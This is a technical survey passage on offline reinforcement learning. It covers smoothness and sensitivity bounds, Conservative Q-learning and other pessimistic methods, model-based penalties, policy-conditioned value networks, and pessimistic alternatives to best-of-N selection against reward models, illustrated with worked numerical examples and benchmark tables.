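Khan and colleagues' study of yeast data shows how a constant can pass at first and fail later. The dataset gives eight measurements between 0 and 1 for each yeast protein, along with the protein's class. They treated choosing a class as an action, with an outcome of 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. The new policy chose classes with probabilities from a fitted model, and the old policy did the same except that it never chose a class to which the model gave a probability below 5 per cent. The table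 shows how often the interval, widened by 0.01 at each end, contained the true value for different sample sizes. A constant that the fitted model violates yields no interval, which counts as a miss.

| Constant L | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 85.9% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 64.6% | 89.7% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| No limit | 75.0% | 95.6% | 99.2% |

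A constant of 2 was compatible with the fitted model in 99.5 per cent of trials with 5,000 samples, but in only 10.6 per cent with 10,000. This may be partly because the model's fitting procedure penalises steep slopes, and the penalty matters less as the dataset grows. Larger constants passed every time, but they assume much less. With L = 5, one protein's outcome places no limit on the outcome of another that differs from it by as little as 0.2 in a single measurement. The last row assumes nothing about smoothness and is correct by design, so its misses at small sample sizes come from sampling error.

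Khan and colleagues advise deciding what a policy must achieve and then finding the largest constant that guarantees it, instead of committing to one constant in advance. In the dose example, suppose the clinic would accept dose 3 if its mean outcome were at least 1. For any constant of 2 or more, the lower limit on that outcome is 4 minus the constant, so dose 3 is guaranteed to be acceptable for constants up to 3. The clinic can then ask its doctors whether the outcome could plausibly fall by more than 3 between doses 2 and 3. In the Yahoo data, the policy with a threshold of 0.3 is guaranteed a click rate of at least 4.5 per cent as long as L is at most 0.5.

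*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) instead uses a 95th-percentile value for the constant. In its tests, which used cases with known answers, the intervals always contained the true effect in the region without overlap, while a standard estimator's intervals missed it more often as overlap shrank. In a new problem, the region without data could be much less smooth than the region used to choose the constant.

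### Hidden causes and changed environments

The dose example assumes that each dose would produce the same average outcome under a new policy as in the recorded data. But if doctors gave dose 2 mainly to sicker patients, its mean of 4 partly reflects their illness, and the drug may work better than it appears to. The environment may also change after the data are collected. Sensitivity models address both problems by assuming a limit on how far the true probabilities can differ from the recorded ones.

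Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the probability of each transition can rise or fall by at most a factor Λ. They then find the lowest and highest values a policy could have. In the worst case, every next state keeps at least 1/Λ of its recorded probability, and the rest moves to the least valuable states until their probabilities have risen by a factor of Λ. The worst-case Bellman equation is

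Q = reward + gamma × [(1/Λ) × average V + (1 - 1/Λ) × average V in the worst cases],

where V is the worst-case value of the next state, and the worst cases are the least valuable fraction 1/(Λ + 1) of outcomes.

For example, suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 2/3 and a state worth 0 with probability 1/3. The average is 6.7. With Λ = 2, the worst third of outcomes is worth 0, so the worst-case average is half of 6.7, or 3.3. Doubling the probability of the bad state to 2/3 leaves 1/3 for the good one, which gives the same result. The best-case average is 8.3.

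Small changes can accumulate over many steps. Suppose the path on the ledge has a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing at each step, so the careful walker's value is 91.0. With Λ = 2 it could be as low as 83.5, and with Λ = 10 as low as 50.3. But if the recorded chance of collapse is exactly zero, it stays zero for any finite Λ, and the value stays at 100.

This model and the smoothness assumption therefore solve different problems. Tang and colleagues trust the records and extend them to untried actions, whereas Bennett and colleagues allow for misleading records but still need data on the states and actions that the policy would reach in the worst case. Like the Lipschitz constant, Λ is a judgement. Bennett and colleagues also assume that hidden influences are independent from one step to the next, which would not hold for a patient's unrecorded genetic condition. Earlier work showed that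 the effects of persistent hidden influences can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

A simple estimator uses only the worst-case Q-function, so any error in that function passes directly into the result. Bennett and colleagues add an estimate of how often the policy would visit each state in the worst case, which cancels most of that error. Their method also gives confidence intervals, so a lower limit can account for both a changed environment and limited data.

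On a simulated control task with 20,000 recorded steps, the corrected estimator had a mean squared error of 0.000005 with Λ = 1, which allows no change, compared with 0.00024 for the simple estimator. With Λ = 4, the errors were 0.0087 and 0.0098, a small difference given how much the results varied over ten repetitions. The correction therefore helped much less when the worst case was far from the data.

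### Smoothness and hidden causes together

*Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, 2026) assumes smoothness while allowing for hidden causes in one-step decisions about doses. It uses two constants. The response constant limits how fast a given group's mean outcome changes with the dose. The selection constant limits how much groups that received different doses would differ if they all received the same one.

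In the dose example, let the response constant be 2 and the selection constant 1, and suppose equally many patients received each dose. For patients who received dose 2, the outcome at dose 3 is still between 2 and 6. Patients who received dose 0 may differ from them by up to 2 at any dose, so their upper limit is 6 + 2 = 8. Their best lower limit comes from the dose 1 group and is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, where the 4 allows for two units of dose and the 1 for the difference between the groups. The limits for patients who received dose 1 are 2 and 7. Averaging over the three groups gives an interval of about 1.7 to 7, compared with 2 to 6 if there are no hidden causes.

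Zhang proves that this is the narrowest interval the two assumptions allow, even for doses outside the recorded range. An earlier method by Kim and colleagues compared each group only with the patients who received its own dose or the dose under evaluation, whereas Zhang's method uses every recorded dose as a reference. This made the intervals about 19 per cent narrower in two sets of simulations, but only 1.3 per cent narrower in a simulation based on a stroke trial. Both methods' intervals always contained the true value. An adaptation of Khan and colleagues' method, which assumes no hidden causes, contained it in only 4 to 14 per cent of cases.

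Hidden causes also make it harder to rule out a constant. The recorded means can differ because the doses differ or because the patients differ, so the data give a lower bound only on the sum of the two constants. In the dose example, the sum must be at least 2. A response constant of 1, which the data ruled out before, is possible again if the selection constant is at least 1.

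## Conservative Q-learning and pessimism in offline learning

A pessimistic learner judges an untried action by the lower limit of its possible value. In the dose example, if the mean outcome can change by up to 4 per unit, dose 3 has a mean between 0 and 8, while dose 1 has a mean of 6, so a pessimistic clinic stays with dose 1. Many offline learning algorithms follow a similar rule, though most do so without an explicit Lipschitz constant. They lower the estimated value of whatever the data cover poorly, then look for the policy with the highest value under the lowered estimates.

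### How overvaluation spreads

Q-learning trains a critic on recorded steps. The target for each step is the reward plus gamma times the highest Q-value in the next state over all actions, including those untried there. Training corrects the critic only at recorded actions, so errors at untried actions remain, and the maximum selects the ones that are too high.

Suppose every action earns 0.1 per step and gamma is 0.99, so the true value is 10 everywhere. In one state, the critic gives an untried action a value of 11. The recorded action that leads to this state then gets a target of 0.1 + 0.99 × 11 = 10.99, and the action before that gets 10.98. Fifty steps back, the error is still about 0.6.

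The overestimate is much larger if the same error occurs in every state. If the critic's estimate for some untried action is always 1 higher than for the recorded ones, and the discount factor is 0.99, each target adds an error of 0.99 to the discounted errors carried over from later states. These errors add up to 99, so the critic estimates a return of 10 as 109. If the estimate for untried actions is instead 2 per cent higher than for the recorded ones, each round of training multiplies the estimates by about 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 1.01, and they grow without limit.

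Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that only unfamiliar actions cause problems during training, because every target uses a next state from the data. Unfamiliar states cause problems later, when the learned policy runs and reaches them.

### The loss of Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar and colleagues' method, CQL, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

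loss = α × (average Q of the policy's actions - average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × average squared Bellman residual

All the averages are over states in the dataset. The first average pushes down the values of actions that the current policy favours, and the second pushes up the values of recorded actions. The number α sets the strength of this penalty. The last term is ordinary Q-learning, which fits the critic to the recorded rewards and transitions.

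The most common version replaces the first average with the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions. This is a smooth approximation of the maximum, so the penalty falls mostly on the actions with the highest current Q-values. The change adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm.

If the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, we can find the minimum of the loss by setting its derivative to zero. This gives

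Q = Bellman target - α × (p/b - 1),

where p is the policy's probability of the action and b is the action's share of the recorded choices in that state.

For example, suppose action A makes up 90 per cent of the data and action B 10 per cent, the new policy takes each half the time, and α is 0.1. The ratio p/b is 0.56 for A and 5 for B. CQL therefore raises the value of A by 0.04 and lowers the value of B by 0.4. The average value under the new policy falls by 0.18.

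### Lower bounds at every action and on average

In this example CQL overvalues action A, so its Q-function is not a lower bound at every action. Kumar and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that in every recorded state the average of Q over the policy's actions is at most the policy's true value. If we drop the second average from the loss, the critic gives a lower bound at every action in every recorded state, but the values are lower than necessary. In the example, A falls by 0.06 and B by 0.5, an average drop of 0.28 instead of 0.18.

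The averaged bound works because the average reduction in a state equals α times the sum of (p - b)²/b over all actions. This sum is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, which is never negative and is zero only if the policies are identical. The reductions also add up over time, so a reduction of 0.18 in every state lowers the estimated return by 18 when gamma is 0.99.

The theorem holds only if α is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the sampling error in the targets, which shrinks like 1/√n for n records. If the policy is very close to the recorded one, the penalty almost vanishes but the sampling error does not, so the required α becomes very large. The policy must also change slowly during training, or the penalty will be based on an outdated policy. Kumar and colleagues therefore gave the policy a lower learning rate than the critic.

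The most awkward condition is that every action must appear in the data for each recorded state. If an action was never recorded in a state, p/b is infinite, and in a table the penalty would push the action's value down without limit. In a neural network, the values of similar actions move together, so the recorded actions limit how far the values of the others fall, but the simple formula no longer applies. Kumar and colleagues extend the theorem to linear functions and to an idealised kind of very wide network, and leave ordinary deep networks as an open problem.

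They checked the bound empirically on three datasets for the simulated hopper. The table shows each method's predicted value minus the true return. The fourth column uses the lowest prediction of 20 separately trained critics, a common protection against overvaluation. BEAR, an earlier method, instead keeps the learned policy close to the one that generated the data.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the second average | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
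|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | -43 | -151 | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixed | -11 | -23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium | -7 | -157 | 885,000 | 4 |

Only the two versions of CQL gave value estimates below the true return. With two critics instead of 20, the overestimate on the medium dataset reached 26 trillion, as we would expect if the estimates grow by a fixed percentage each round. The comparison covers one robot and measures averages over the dataset, so it supports the averaged bound but doesn't test the state-by-state bound.

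CQL also learned better policies, especially from mixed data. On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. From a mixture of random and expert hopper runs, CQL scored 110.5 and the next best method scored 11.1. CQL had no advantage on some other datasets. On the hopper's medium-expert data, for example, copying the recorded actions scored 111.9 and CQL scored 111.0.

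A maze experiment by Jeen shows the effect more directly. Jeen removed every leftward move from the dataset and asked agents to reach two goals. The ordinary method overvalued the missing moves and reached neither goal, while a version that lowered its value estimates for those moves reached both.

### Why the data need to cover only one good policy

CQL's lower bound doesn't by itself show that the chosen policy is good, since zero is also a valid lower bound for every policy when rewards can't be negative. A more general argument for pessimism fills this gap.

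Suppose one action has a success rate of 0.60 over 10,000 trials, and another has a success rate of 0.75 over 4. Three successes in four trials are weak evidence, because an action with a true success rate of 0.5 does at least that well 31 per cent of the time. If we subtract 1/√n from each observed rate, where n is the number of trials, the first action scores 0.60 - 0.01 = 0.59 and the second scores 0.75 - 0.50 = 0.25, so we choose the first.

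The penalty matters more when many actions have rarely been tried. Among 1,000 actions with a true success rate of 0.5 and four trials each, about 62 will succeed every time. A learner that compares plain averages will choose one of those. With the penalty, a perfect record over four trials scores 0.5, which is still below 0.59. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this problem spurious correlation, because the choice of action and the errors in the value estimates depend on the same data.

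Penalties are valid if each estimate is off by at most its own penalty. The lowered estimates are then never above the true values, and the best action's lowered estimate is at most twice its penalty below its true value. The learner chooses the action with the highest lowered estimate, and that action's true value is at least as high as its lowered estimate. The learner therefore loses at most twice the best action's penalty. If the action with 10,000 trials is the best, the loss is at most 0.02, no matter how poorly the data cover the others. The earlier 2e bound depends on the largest error of any action, here 0.5, so it allows a loss of 1.

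Jin and colleagues extend this to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it estimates the reward plus the value of what follows, subtracts the penalty, and picks the action with the highest result. If the penalty is valid, the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. The data therefore need to cover only the best policy well.

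This argument still depends on a uniform bound, because the penalty must be valid at every state and action at once. But the bound can vary in size, and it can be very large where the best policy never goes. In the example, a penalty of 1/√n is slightly too small to be safe, because a standard inequality guarantees only a 73 per cent chance that it covers the error of a given action. For 95 per cent confidence about both actions, we need about 1.5/√n, and for 1,000 actions about 2.3/√n.

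Pessimism can lead the learner to choose a worse action when the data hardly cover the best one. If the second action really is worth 0.75, the learner gives up 0.15 by choosing the first. Jin and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on theirs in the worst case by more than factors of the number of features and steps. However, the guarantee may be uninformative when the best policy goes entirely outside the data. According to *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021), it can include a constant of order H² for a task with H steps, even though no return exceeds H.

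### Pessimism about whole functions

Penalising each step separately can count the same uncertainty more than once. Suppose a policy earns 5 + x at its first step and 5 - x at its second, and the data show only that x is between -1 and 1. The policy earns 10 in total whatever x is. Lowering each reward to its lowest possible value gives an estimate of 4 + 4 = 8, even though no single value of x makes both rewards 4.

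*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Xie and colleagues, avoids this double counting. For each policy, the method considers every Q-function in a chosen class whose Bellman residual for that policy is small on the data. It scores the policy by the lowest starting value that any of these functions gives, then selects the policy with the highest score. In the example, the score is 10.

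Lipschitz value iteration computes its lower bound in a similar way, but it requires the Bellman equations to hold exactly. Bellman-consistent pessimism allows a small residual because random outcomes make the equations noisy. The user has to set how large this residual can be. If the threshold is too small, the method may exclude the true Q-function, and if it is too large, the scores are too low.

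The guarantee requires the function class to be Bellman complete for every policy the method compares. Searching over all those functions and policies also takes a lot of computation, so the exact method is mainly of theoretical interest.

### Turning model error into a reward penalty

In 2020 Tianhe Yu and colleagues published MOPO, a method that learns a model of the environment from the dataset and then trains a policy in that model. They state the smoothness assumption explicitly.

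MOPO's theory relies on almost the same inequality as Dann and colleagues' Error-MDP, but it adds up the errors along the policy's path in the model, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the true value function. The method subtracts

gamma × L × (Wasserstein distance)

from the reward at every step, where the distance is between the predicted and true next states. Any policy's return in the penalised model is then a lower bound on its true return. Dann and colleagues look for policies that expose a simulator's faults, whereas MOPO steers the policy away from those faults.

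Suppose a model of the ledge wrongly predicts that stepping off is harmless. The distance between being on and off the path is 1, and the true value function falls by 100 over that distance, so L is 100. The penalty for stepping off is then 0.99 × 100 × 1 = 99. An agent that steps off once and then, in the model, continues along the path gets 1 - 99 + 0.99 × 100 = 1, which is exactly the true value of stepping off.

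In chaotic tasks the value function may have no Lipschitz constant. The penalty can then be the TV distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions, multiplied by the full range of the value function. This is usually much larger than a penalty based on a Lipschitz constant.

Either way, the calculation requires the model's true error, and an offline learner doesn't know that error where data are missing. In practice, MOPO trains several models and bases the penalty on their uncertainty. On the ledge, models trained only on careful walking could all predict that stepping off is harmless, and their agreement would remove the penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, found a similar weakness in a one-dimensional navigation task, where an ensemble of models often failed to flag unfamiliar actions. The theorem gives a lower bound only if the estimated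 error is at least as large as the true error, and agreement among models doesn't guarantee that.

### Trusting values only near the data

Some methods restrict which actions can enter a Bellman target instead of penalising their values. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compares the main kinds of restriction.

One kind of constraint keeps the policy's action probabilities close to those in the data. Mao and colleagues put CQL in this group because its penalty has that effect. They prove that such a policy can improve only by a limited amount on the policy that collected the data, so it may gain little from a few excellent runs among many poor ones. A stricter constraint allows only recorded actions, which avoids extrapolation but can miss better actions nearby. The most permissive constraint allows any action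 that the data-collecting policy had a reasonable chance of taking, but it requires an accurate model of that policy.

Mao and colleagues' method, ANQ, allows any action within a certain distance of a recorded action in the same state. It assumes that the critic's values are reliable for actions close to recorded ones. For an idealised wide network, Mao and colleagues bound the difference between the critic's values for a recorded action and for another action at distance ε. For small ε the bound shrinks like √ε, so a distance 100 times smaller gives a bound only about 10 times smaller.

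This bound limits how sharply the critic's output can change, but the true values could change more sharply. When the ball sits on the crest of the ridge from the chaotic examples, a single push of one millionth lowers the true value by about 82 out of a possible 100 if the controller never corrects it. A critic can give pushing and not pushing nearly the same value and be badly wrong about one of them.

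Mao and colleagues also bound how much a small change of action can alter the states the policy visits. If the next-state probabilities are K-Lipschitz in the action, the TV distance between the two distributions of visited states is at most gamma × K × ε / (2 × (1 - gamma)) for a radius of ε. With K = 1 and gamma = 0.99, this bound is about 0.5 at a radius of 0.01 and about 1, the maximum possible TV distance, at a radius of 0.02. Deterministic environments with continuous states usually have no finite K, because two different next states are at a TV distance of 1 however close they are.

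ANQ is adaptive in that it sets a separate radius, ε × exp(-α × advantage), for each recorded action. With α at 1, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a radius of 0.37ε, and one with an advantage of -1 gets 2.7ε. The method therefore searches widely around poor actions, where there is more to gain, and stays close to good ones.

*Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also restricts the search to actions near the data, and it limits how far the remaining errors can spread. Its Bellman target blends the highest value among nearby actions with the highest value among recorded actions. Suppose using the nearby actions' highest value adds an error of 1 at each update. With gamma at 0.99, the errors add up to 99 if that value gets full weight, but only about 25 if it gets a weight of 0.25.

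A further option is to impose a hard limit on the critic's own Lipschitz constant.

### When pessimism goes too far

A penalty large enough to guarantee a lower bound may also make good actions look worse than they are. CQL does little more than imitate the recorded policy when α is very large, but it may overvalue untried actions again when α is small. Kim and Oh (2026) report in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that several groups have found CQL's performance very sensitive to the choice of α.

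Conservative Peng's Q(λ), or CPQL, keeps CQL's penalty but computes the Bellman target from several consecutive recorded steps. Ordinary CQL uses one recorded step and then the critic's value for the learned policy's next action. CPQL uses more of the recorded run and gives the critic's value less weight at each step. In the exact case without a penalty, this is the same as evaluating a mixed policy that follows the recorded behaviour with probability λ at each step and the learned policy otherwise. If λ is 0.5, a constant overvaluation of 1 for the learned policy's actions adds up to 49.5 instead of 99, so a smaller α is enough to control it.

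Kim and Oh prove that the mixed policy does at least as well as the recorded one, apart from sampling error. They also bound how far the mixed policy falls short of the best policy. One term of this bound is 2λR/(1 - gamma)² times the average TV between the best and recorded policies, where R is the largest absolute reward. With λ at 0.5, R at 1, gamma at 0.99 and an average TV of 0.1, this term is 1,000, but two returns can differ by at most 200. The theorems also apply only to the mixed policy, not to the learned policy on its own.

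Wang and colleagues try to penalise only harmful actions. Their method, DOSER, trains a diffusion model to remove noise from the recorded actions. If the model reconstructs an action poorly from a noisy version, DOSER treats that action as unfamiliar. It then uses a learned model to predict the next state. An unfamiliar action counts as harmful if this state is also unfamiliar, or has a lower value than the state that the best familiar action leads to. DOSER pulls the values of harmful actions towards the lowest possible return and gives other unfamiliar actions a bonus.

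The table compares average D4RL scores for three simulated robots. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" data from all of that policy's training up to that point, and "medium-expert" data from both half-trained and expert policies. The scores for copying, CQL and CPQL come from Kim and Oh, and those for DOSER from Wang and colleagues.

| Dataset type | Copying | CQL | CPQL | DOSER |
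|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 56.1 | 57.8 | 85.4 | 86.1 |
| Medium-replay | 24.8 | 72.0 | 86.9 | 87.3 |
| Medium-expert | 62.7 | 96.4 | 106.5 | 106.2 |
| All nine datasets | 47.9 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 93.2 |

The two newer methods are nearly tied, and both are well ahead of CQL. CPQL also outperformed CQL on a harder set of six maze tasks, with a total score of 397.6 to 303.6, although CQL did better on one maze, 84.0 to 68.6. When Kim and Oh varied α on the walking robot, CPQL's scores changed less than CQL's.

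DOSER's own tests suggest that the uniform penalty was not CQL's main problem. DOSER had most of its lead over CQL even when it penalized all unfamiliar actions uniformly, averaging 91.6. Distinguishing harmful actions from the others raised the average to 92.1, and adding the bonus raised it to 93.2. Better detection of unfamiliar actions may explain much of the lead, though DOSER also trains its critic differently.

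Selective penalties also restore some of the risk that pessimism was meant to remove. On the ledge, a model trained on careful walking might predict that stepping off leaves the agent on the path. The predicted state would be familiar and have the same value as before, so DOSER's rule would classify stepping off as beneficial. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the learned model's accuracy.

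Too much pessimism can also harm an agent that later continues learning online. Kim and Oh trained agents offline for 250,000 steps and then online for 300,000. With CQL, performance dropped when online training began, and a larger α made the drop worse. Agents that started from CPQL's critic avoided the drop or recovered quickly.

### What partial coverage cannot guarantee

Jin and colleagues proved that the data only needs to cover the best policy if the penalty is valid. In large state spaces, finding a valid penalty is hard. Each state may appear only once in the data, with one action, so we can't tell from the data which other actions the old policy might have taken there.

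In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) study the setting that CQL is meant for, where the data cover the best policy and the learner's function class contains the optimal Q-function. They prove that these conditions are not enough for efficient learning, even if the class is also Bellman complete for the optimal policy's equation. This doesn't contradict the guarantees above, which assume more. For instance, Bellman-consistent pessimism needs completeness for every policy it compares.

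Wider coverage alone doesn't solve the problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a similar impossibility result when the data cover every policy but the class is not complete. Its hard cases involve over-coverage, in which the dataset also contains states that no policy would reach from the start. Data from those states can mislead a learner that can't tell them apart from the relevant ones.

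Miyaguchi (2024), in *Worst-Case Offline Reinforcement Learning with Arbitrary Data Support*, drops the coverage condition and changes the goal. Many environments could have produced the same distribution of data. Miyaguchi defines a policy's worst-case value as the lowest return it would earn in any of them, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this value equals the policy's return in an environment where every action the old policy would never take leads to a dead end with no further reward. A policy that stays within the data keeps its true value, and any other policy's value can only fall. With data from the careful walker on the ledge, careful walking gets its true value of 100, and stepping off gets 0, close to its true value of 1. But stepping off would also get 0 if it led to a place with a reward of 1 at every step.

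If the data covers the states and actions that some optimal policy visits, a policy that is near-optimal by the worst-case measure is also near-optimal in reality. Otherwise, the guarantee holds only for the worst-case measure, and the learner may miss a much better policy.

The method needs about 1/(ε² × (1 - gamma)⁴) recorded steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, where ε is the error as a fraction of the highest possible return. With ε at 0.1 and gamma at 0.99, this is 10 billion steps, compared with 100 trillion under an earlier bound with similarly weak assumptions. The new method still requires function classes that contain good approximations to the worst-case optimal value function and to a related function that compares how often each state occurs under the policy and in the data.

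### Pessimism about learned rewards

Language-model developers face a one-step version of the same problem. They often train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate a response, generate many responses to a prompt, and keep the one with the highest predicted rating. The more responses they generate, the more likely they are to keep one that the reward model overrates.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes a pessimistic alternative to picking the top-scoring response. The algorithm accepts a response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. The resulting policy maximises the average score minus a multiple of the chi-squared divergence from the original model, the same divergence that appears in CQL's averaged bound. The paper proves that the algorithm's performance doesn't deteriorate as it generates more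 responses, unlike that of picking the top score.

Suppose ordinary responses have accurate scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, but one response in 10,000 is poor and is wrongly scored 2. If we generate 10,000 responses and keep the one with the highest score, we choose a poor response 63 per cent of the time. If we instead sample from the distribution that maximizes the average score minus 0.05 times the chi-squared divergence from the original distribution, we never choose responses that score below about 0.55. We then choose a poor response only 0.14 per cent of the time, and the average score of the ordinary responses we choose rises from 0.5 to 0.85.

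This protection depends on the overrated responses being rare. If one response in ten is poor and has a score of 2, the same penalty raises the threshold to 1, and the algorithm chooses only poor responses.

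## Value networks that take the policy as an input

An ordinary critic estimates the value of one policy. As the policy changes, training gradually overwrites what the critic learned about earlier versions. A policy-conditioned critic takes a description of the policy as an extra input, so one network can predict the returns of many policies, including untried ones.

A value network that takes the policy as an input is a single function V(θ) that predicts a policy's value from its parameters θ. The estimates for two policies differ by at most the Lipschitz constant of V times the distance between their parameters. We can calculate the slope of V at any θ by differentiating the network.

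On the ledge, a policy needs only one parameter, the probability p of stepping off at each step. The true return is 1/(0.01 + 0.99p), which has a slope of -9,900 at p = 0 but only about -83 at p = 0.1. A network that is accurate for every p therefore needs a Lipschitz constant of 9,900. If its training data cover only p = 0.1 and p = 0.2, with returns of 9.2 and 4.8, a straight line through them predicts a return of 13.5 for the careful walker (p = 0), whose true return is 100. The line still slopes downward, as the true return does, so following its slope to higher predicted returns leads to the best policy, p = 0.

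### Climbing the critic's gradient

An agent can use such a network to improve a policy without new trials. It holds the network fixed and repeatedly changes the policy parameters θ in the direction that increases V(θ) fastest. This search may favour policies whose values the network overestimates, just as Q-learning's maximum may favour untried actions whose values are overestimated.

The ball on the ridge shows how this can go wrong. At each step, its distance from the crest doubles and the controller pushes it back by k times the distance it had before doubling. If the ball starts at distance 0.1 and gamma is 0.99, the return is 90 with k = 1, which keeps the ball where it is, and 99.8 with k = 1.5. A network trained on these two policies might extrapolate linearly and predict a return of 149 for k = 4, although no policy can earn more than 100. The actual return is 2.5, because each push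 throws the ball to twice its former distance on the other side of the crest. The best setting is k = 2, so increasing k slightly from 1.5 improves the policy, but following the predicted trend to k = 4 makes it much worse.

### Raw weights

*Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives the critic the policy's weights as a list of numbers. In the simplest version, the algorithm adds random noise to the current policy's weights before each episode, runs the resulting policy, and stores its weights with the total reward. The critic learns to predict this total from the weights, and the algorithm then follows the critic's gradient to update the policy's weights and increase the predicted total. Two other versions also take the state, or the state and the action, and use temporal difference learning, so they can learn from parts of an episode.

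The version that also takes the action as an input can estimate a term in the policy gradient that standard off-policy methods usually ignore. Changing the policy's weights changes its current action, but it also changes Q for any given action, because the policy will act differently later. An ordinary critic can't estimate this second effect because it doesn't take the policy as an input. When Faccio and colleagues removed the term, performance dropped significantly on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, and less on Hopper.

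To test the critic on new policies, they froze it during training on Swimmer and trained five linear policies from random weights, using only the critic's gradient. After 100,000 steps of experience, no policy in the critic's training data had a return above 225, but the new policies averaged 297. They had tuned the learning rate for this test on Swimmer, so the result shows what is possible more than what to expect on a new task.

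A harder test used a fixed dataset of 100,000 steps in which the policy changed every 200 steps, so the data contained no complete episode from any one policy. The best policy in the dataset had a return of 58. New policies trained against the critic reached 237 and later fell to 167.

Across several tasks, the return of a policy trained on a frozen critic rose to a spike and then declined. Faccio and colleagues attribute the decline to policies entering regions of weight space that the critic's data did not cover. They suggest using the width of the spike to decide how many training steps to take, though measuring that width requires trials in the real environment. When the policies were networks with two hidden layers instead of linear functions, frozen critics worked about as well only in the simplest environments.

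The hazard is smaller in ordinary training because, after a few steps, the algorithm runs a noisy copy of the updated policy and adds the result to its data. The critic then only has to be accurate near the current policy. The new data helps correct mistakes after they happen but doesn't guarantee that any single update is safe.

### A learned description of the policy

Raw weights are an awkward input because there may be thousands of them, and very different lists of weights can describe the same behaviour. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list but not the policy.

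Tang, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function*, replace the list with 64 numbers. An encoder network computes them from the policy's weights or from a sample of its states and actions. The encoder can learn from the critic's prediction error alone or with an added task, such as telling policies apart. The critic, which they call a policy-extended value function, trains on recorded returns from the current and earlier policies.

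They avoid the hazard by updating the policy with PPO instead of following the critic's gradient. The critic only supplies better value estimates. One reason they give is that a training run produces far fewer policies than states and actions, so the critic's gradient with respect to the policy can be badly wrong.

The table shows the best average return during training over ten runs. In the "random" column, the critic receives a meaningless vector for each policy. In the last column, an encoder reads the policy's weights and learns to tell policies apart.

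| Task | Ordinary PPO | Random | Raw weights | Learned description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,621 | 2,470 | 2,325 | 3,725 |
| Hopper | 1,639 | 1,226 | 1,097 | 2,351 |
| Walker | 1,505 | 1,269 | 317 | 2,038 |
| Ant | 2,835 | 2,742 | 2,143 | 4,019 |
| Double pendulum | 9,344 | 9,355 | 8,856 | 9,355 |
| Lunar lander | 219 | 226 | -22 | 239 |

The learned description improved on PPO by about 40 per cent on the first four tasks. Ordinary PPO was already close to the best possible return on the other two. Raw weights did worse than random vectors on every task. Since the critic with random vectors also trained on old data, the extra data alone can't explain the gain.

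These experiments test the critic only mildly on better policies. Tang and colleagues used small policy networks on seven tasks and measured the critic's error on each updated policy before training the critic on it. This error was almost always lower than an ordinary critic's. But each new policy was usually only slightly better than the last, so the critic did not have to extrapolate far.

Their explanation uses a Lipschitz constant for the critic's error. Suppose training on policy A multiplies the error there by a factor c, and the error at policy B was at least as large beforehand. If the error after training has a Lipschitz constant of L, then

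new error at B ≤ c × old error at B + L × distance(A, B).

If c = 0.5, the old error is 10, L = 20 and the distance is 0.1, the new error at B is at most 7, even though the critic did not train on B.

Tang and colleagues argue that L is finite because a network with finite weights has a finite Lipschitz constant and the true values of two policies differ by a finite amount. The second reason is not sufficient, because a finite difference can still be very large compared with the distance between the policies, as it is on the ridge. For the randomised policies that PPO trains, the general bound in TV supplies the missing limit, but its constant can be as large as 10,000 when gamma is 0.99.

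### Actions in a few probe states

*General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States* (Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) represents a policy by the actions it takes in a small set of probe states. The critic predicts the policy's return from these actions. Jean Harb and colleagues introduced this technique, called policy fingerprinting, in 2020. Training adjusts the probe states along with the critic's weights, so that a policy's actions in those states become more informative about its return. The training target is again the total reward of an episode.

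On Swimmer, a policy with about 70,000 weights is reduced to 400 numbers, its actions in 200 probe states. The critic can also evaluate policies whose architecture differs from those it was trained on. After training the critic on deep networks, Faccio and colleagues froze it and used its gradient to train a linear policy from scratch. This policy got a return of 345, slightly less than the 360 of the best network in the training data.

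They got a much larger improvement on classifying handwritten digits, a task without sequences of actions. The critic trained only on networks with at most 12 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives about 10. A new network trained by following the frozen critic's gradient reached 65 per cent on test images. The critic's predictions were fairly accurate for about 80 steps and then got worse. This is good evidence that a critic can combine information from many bad policies to produce a much better one. But a classifier's mistakes don't build up over time, so its score probably varies more smoothly with its weights than a robot's return over hundreds of steps does.

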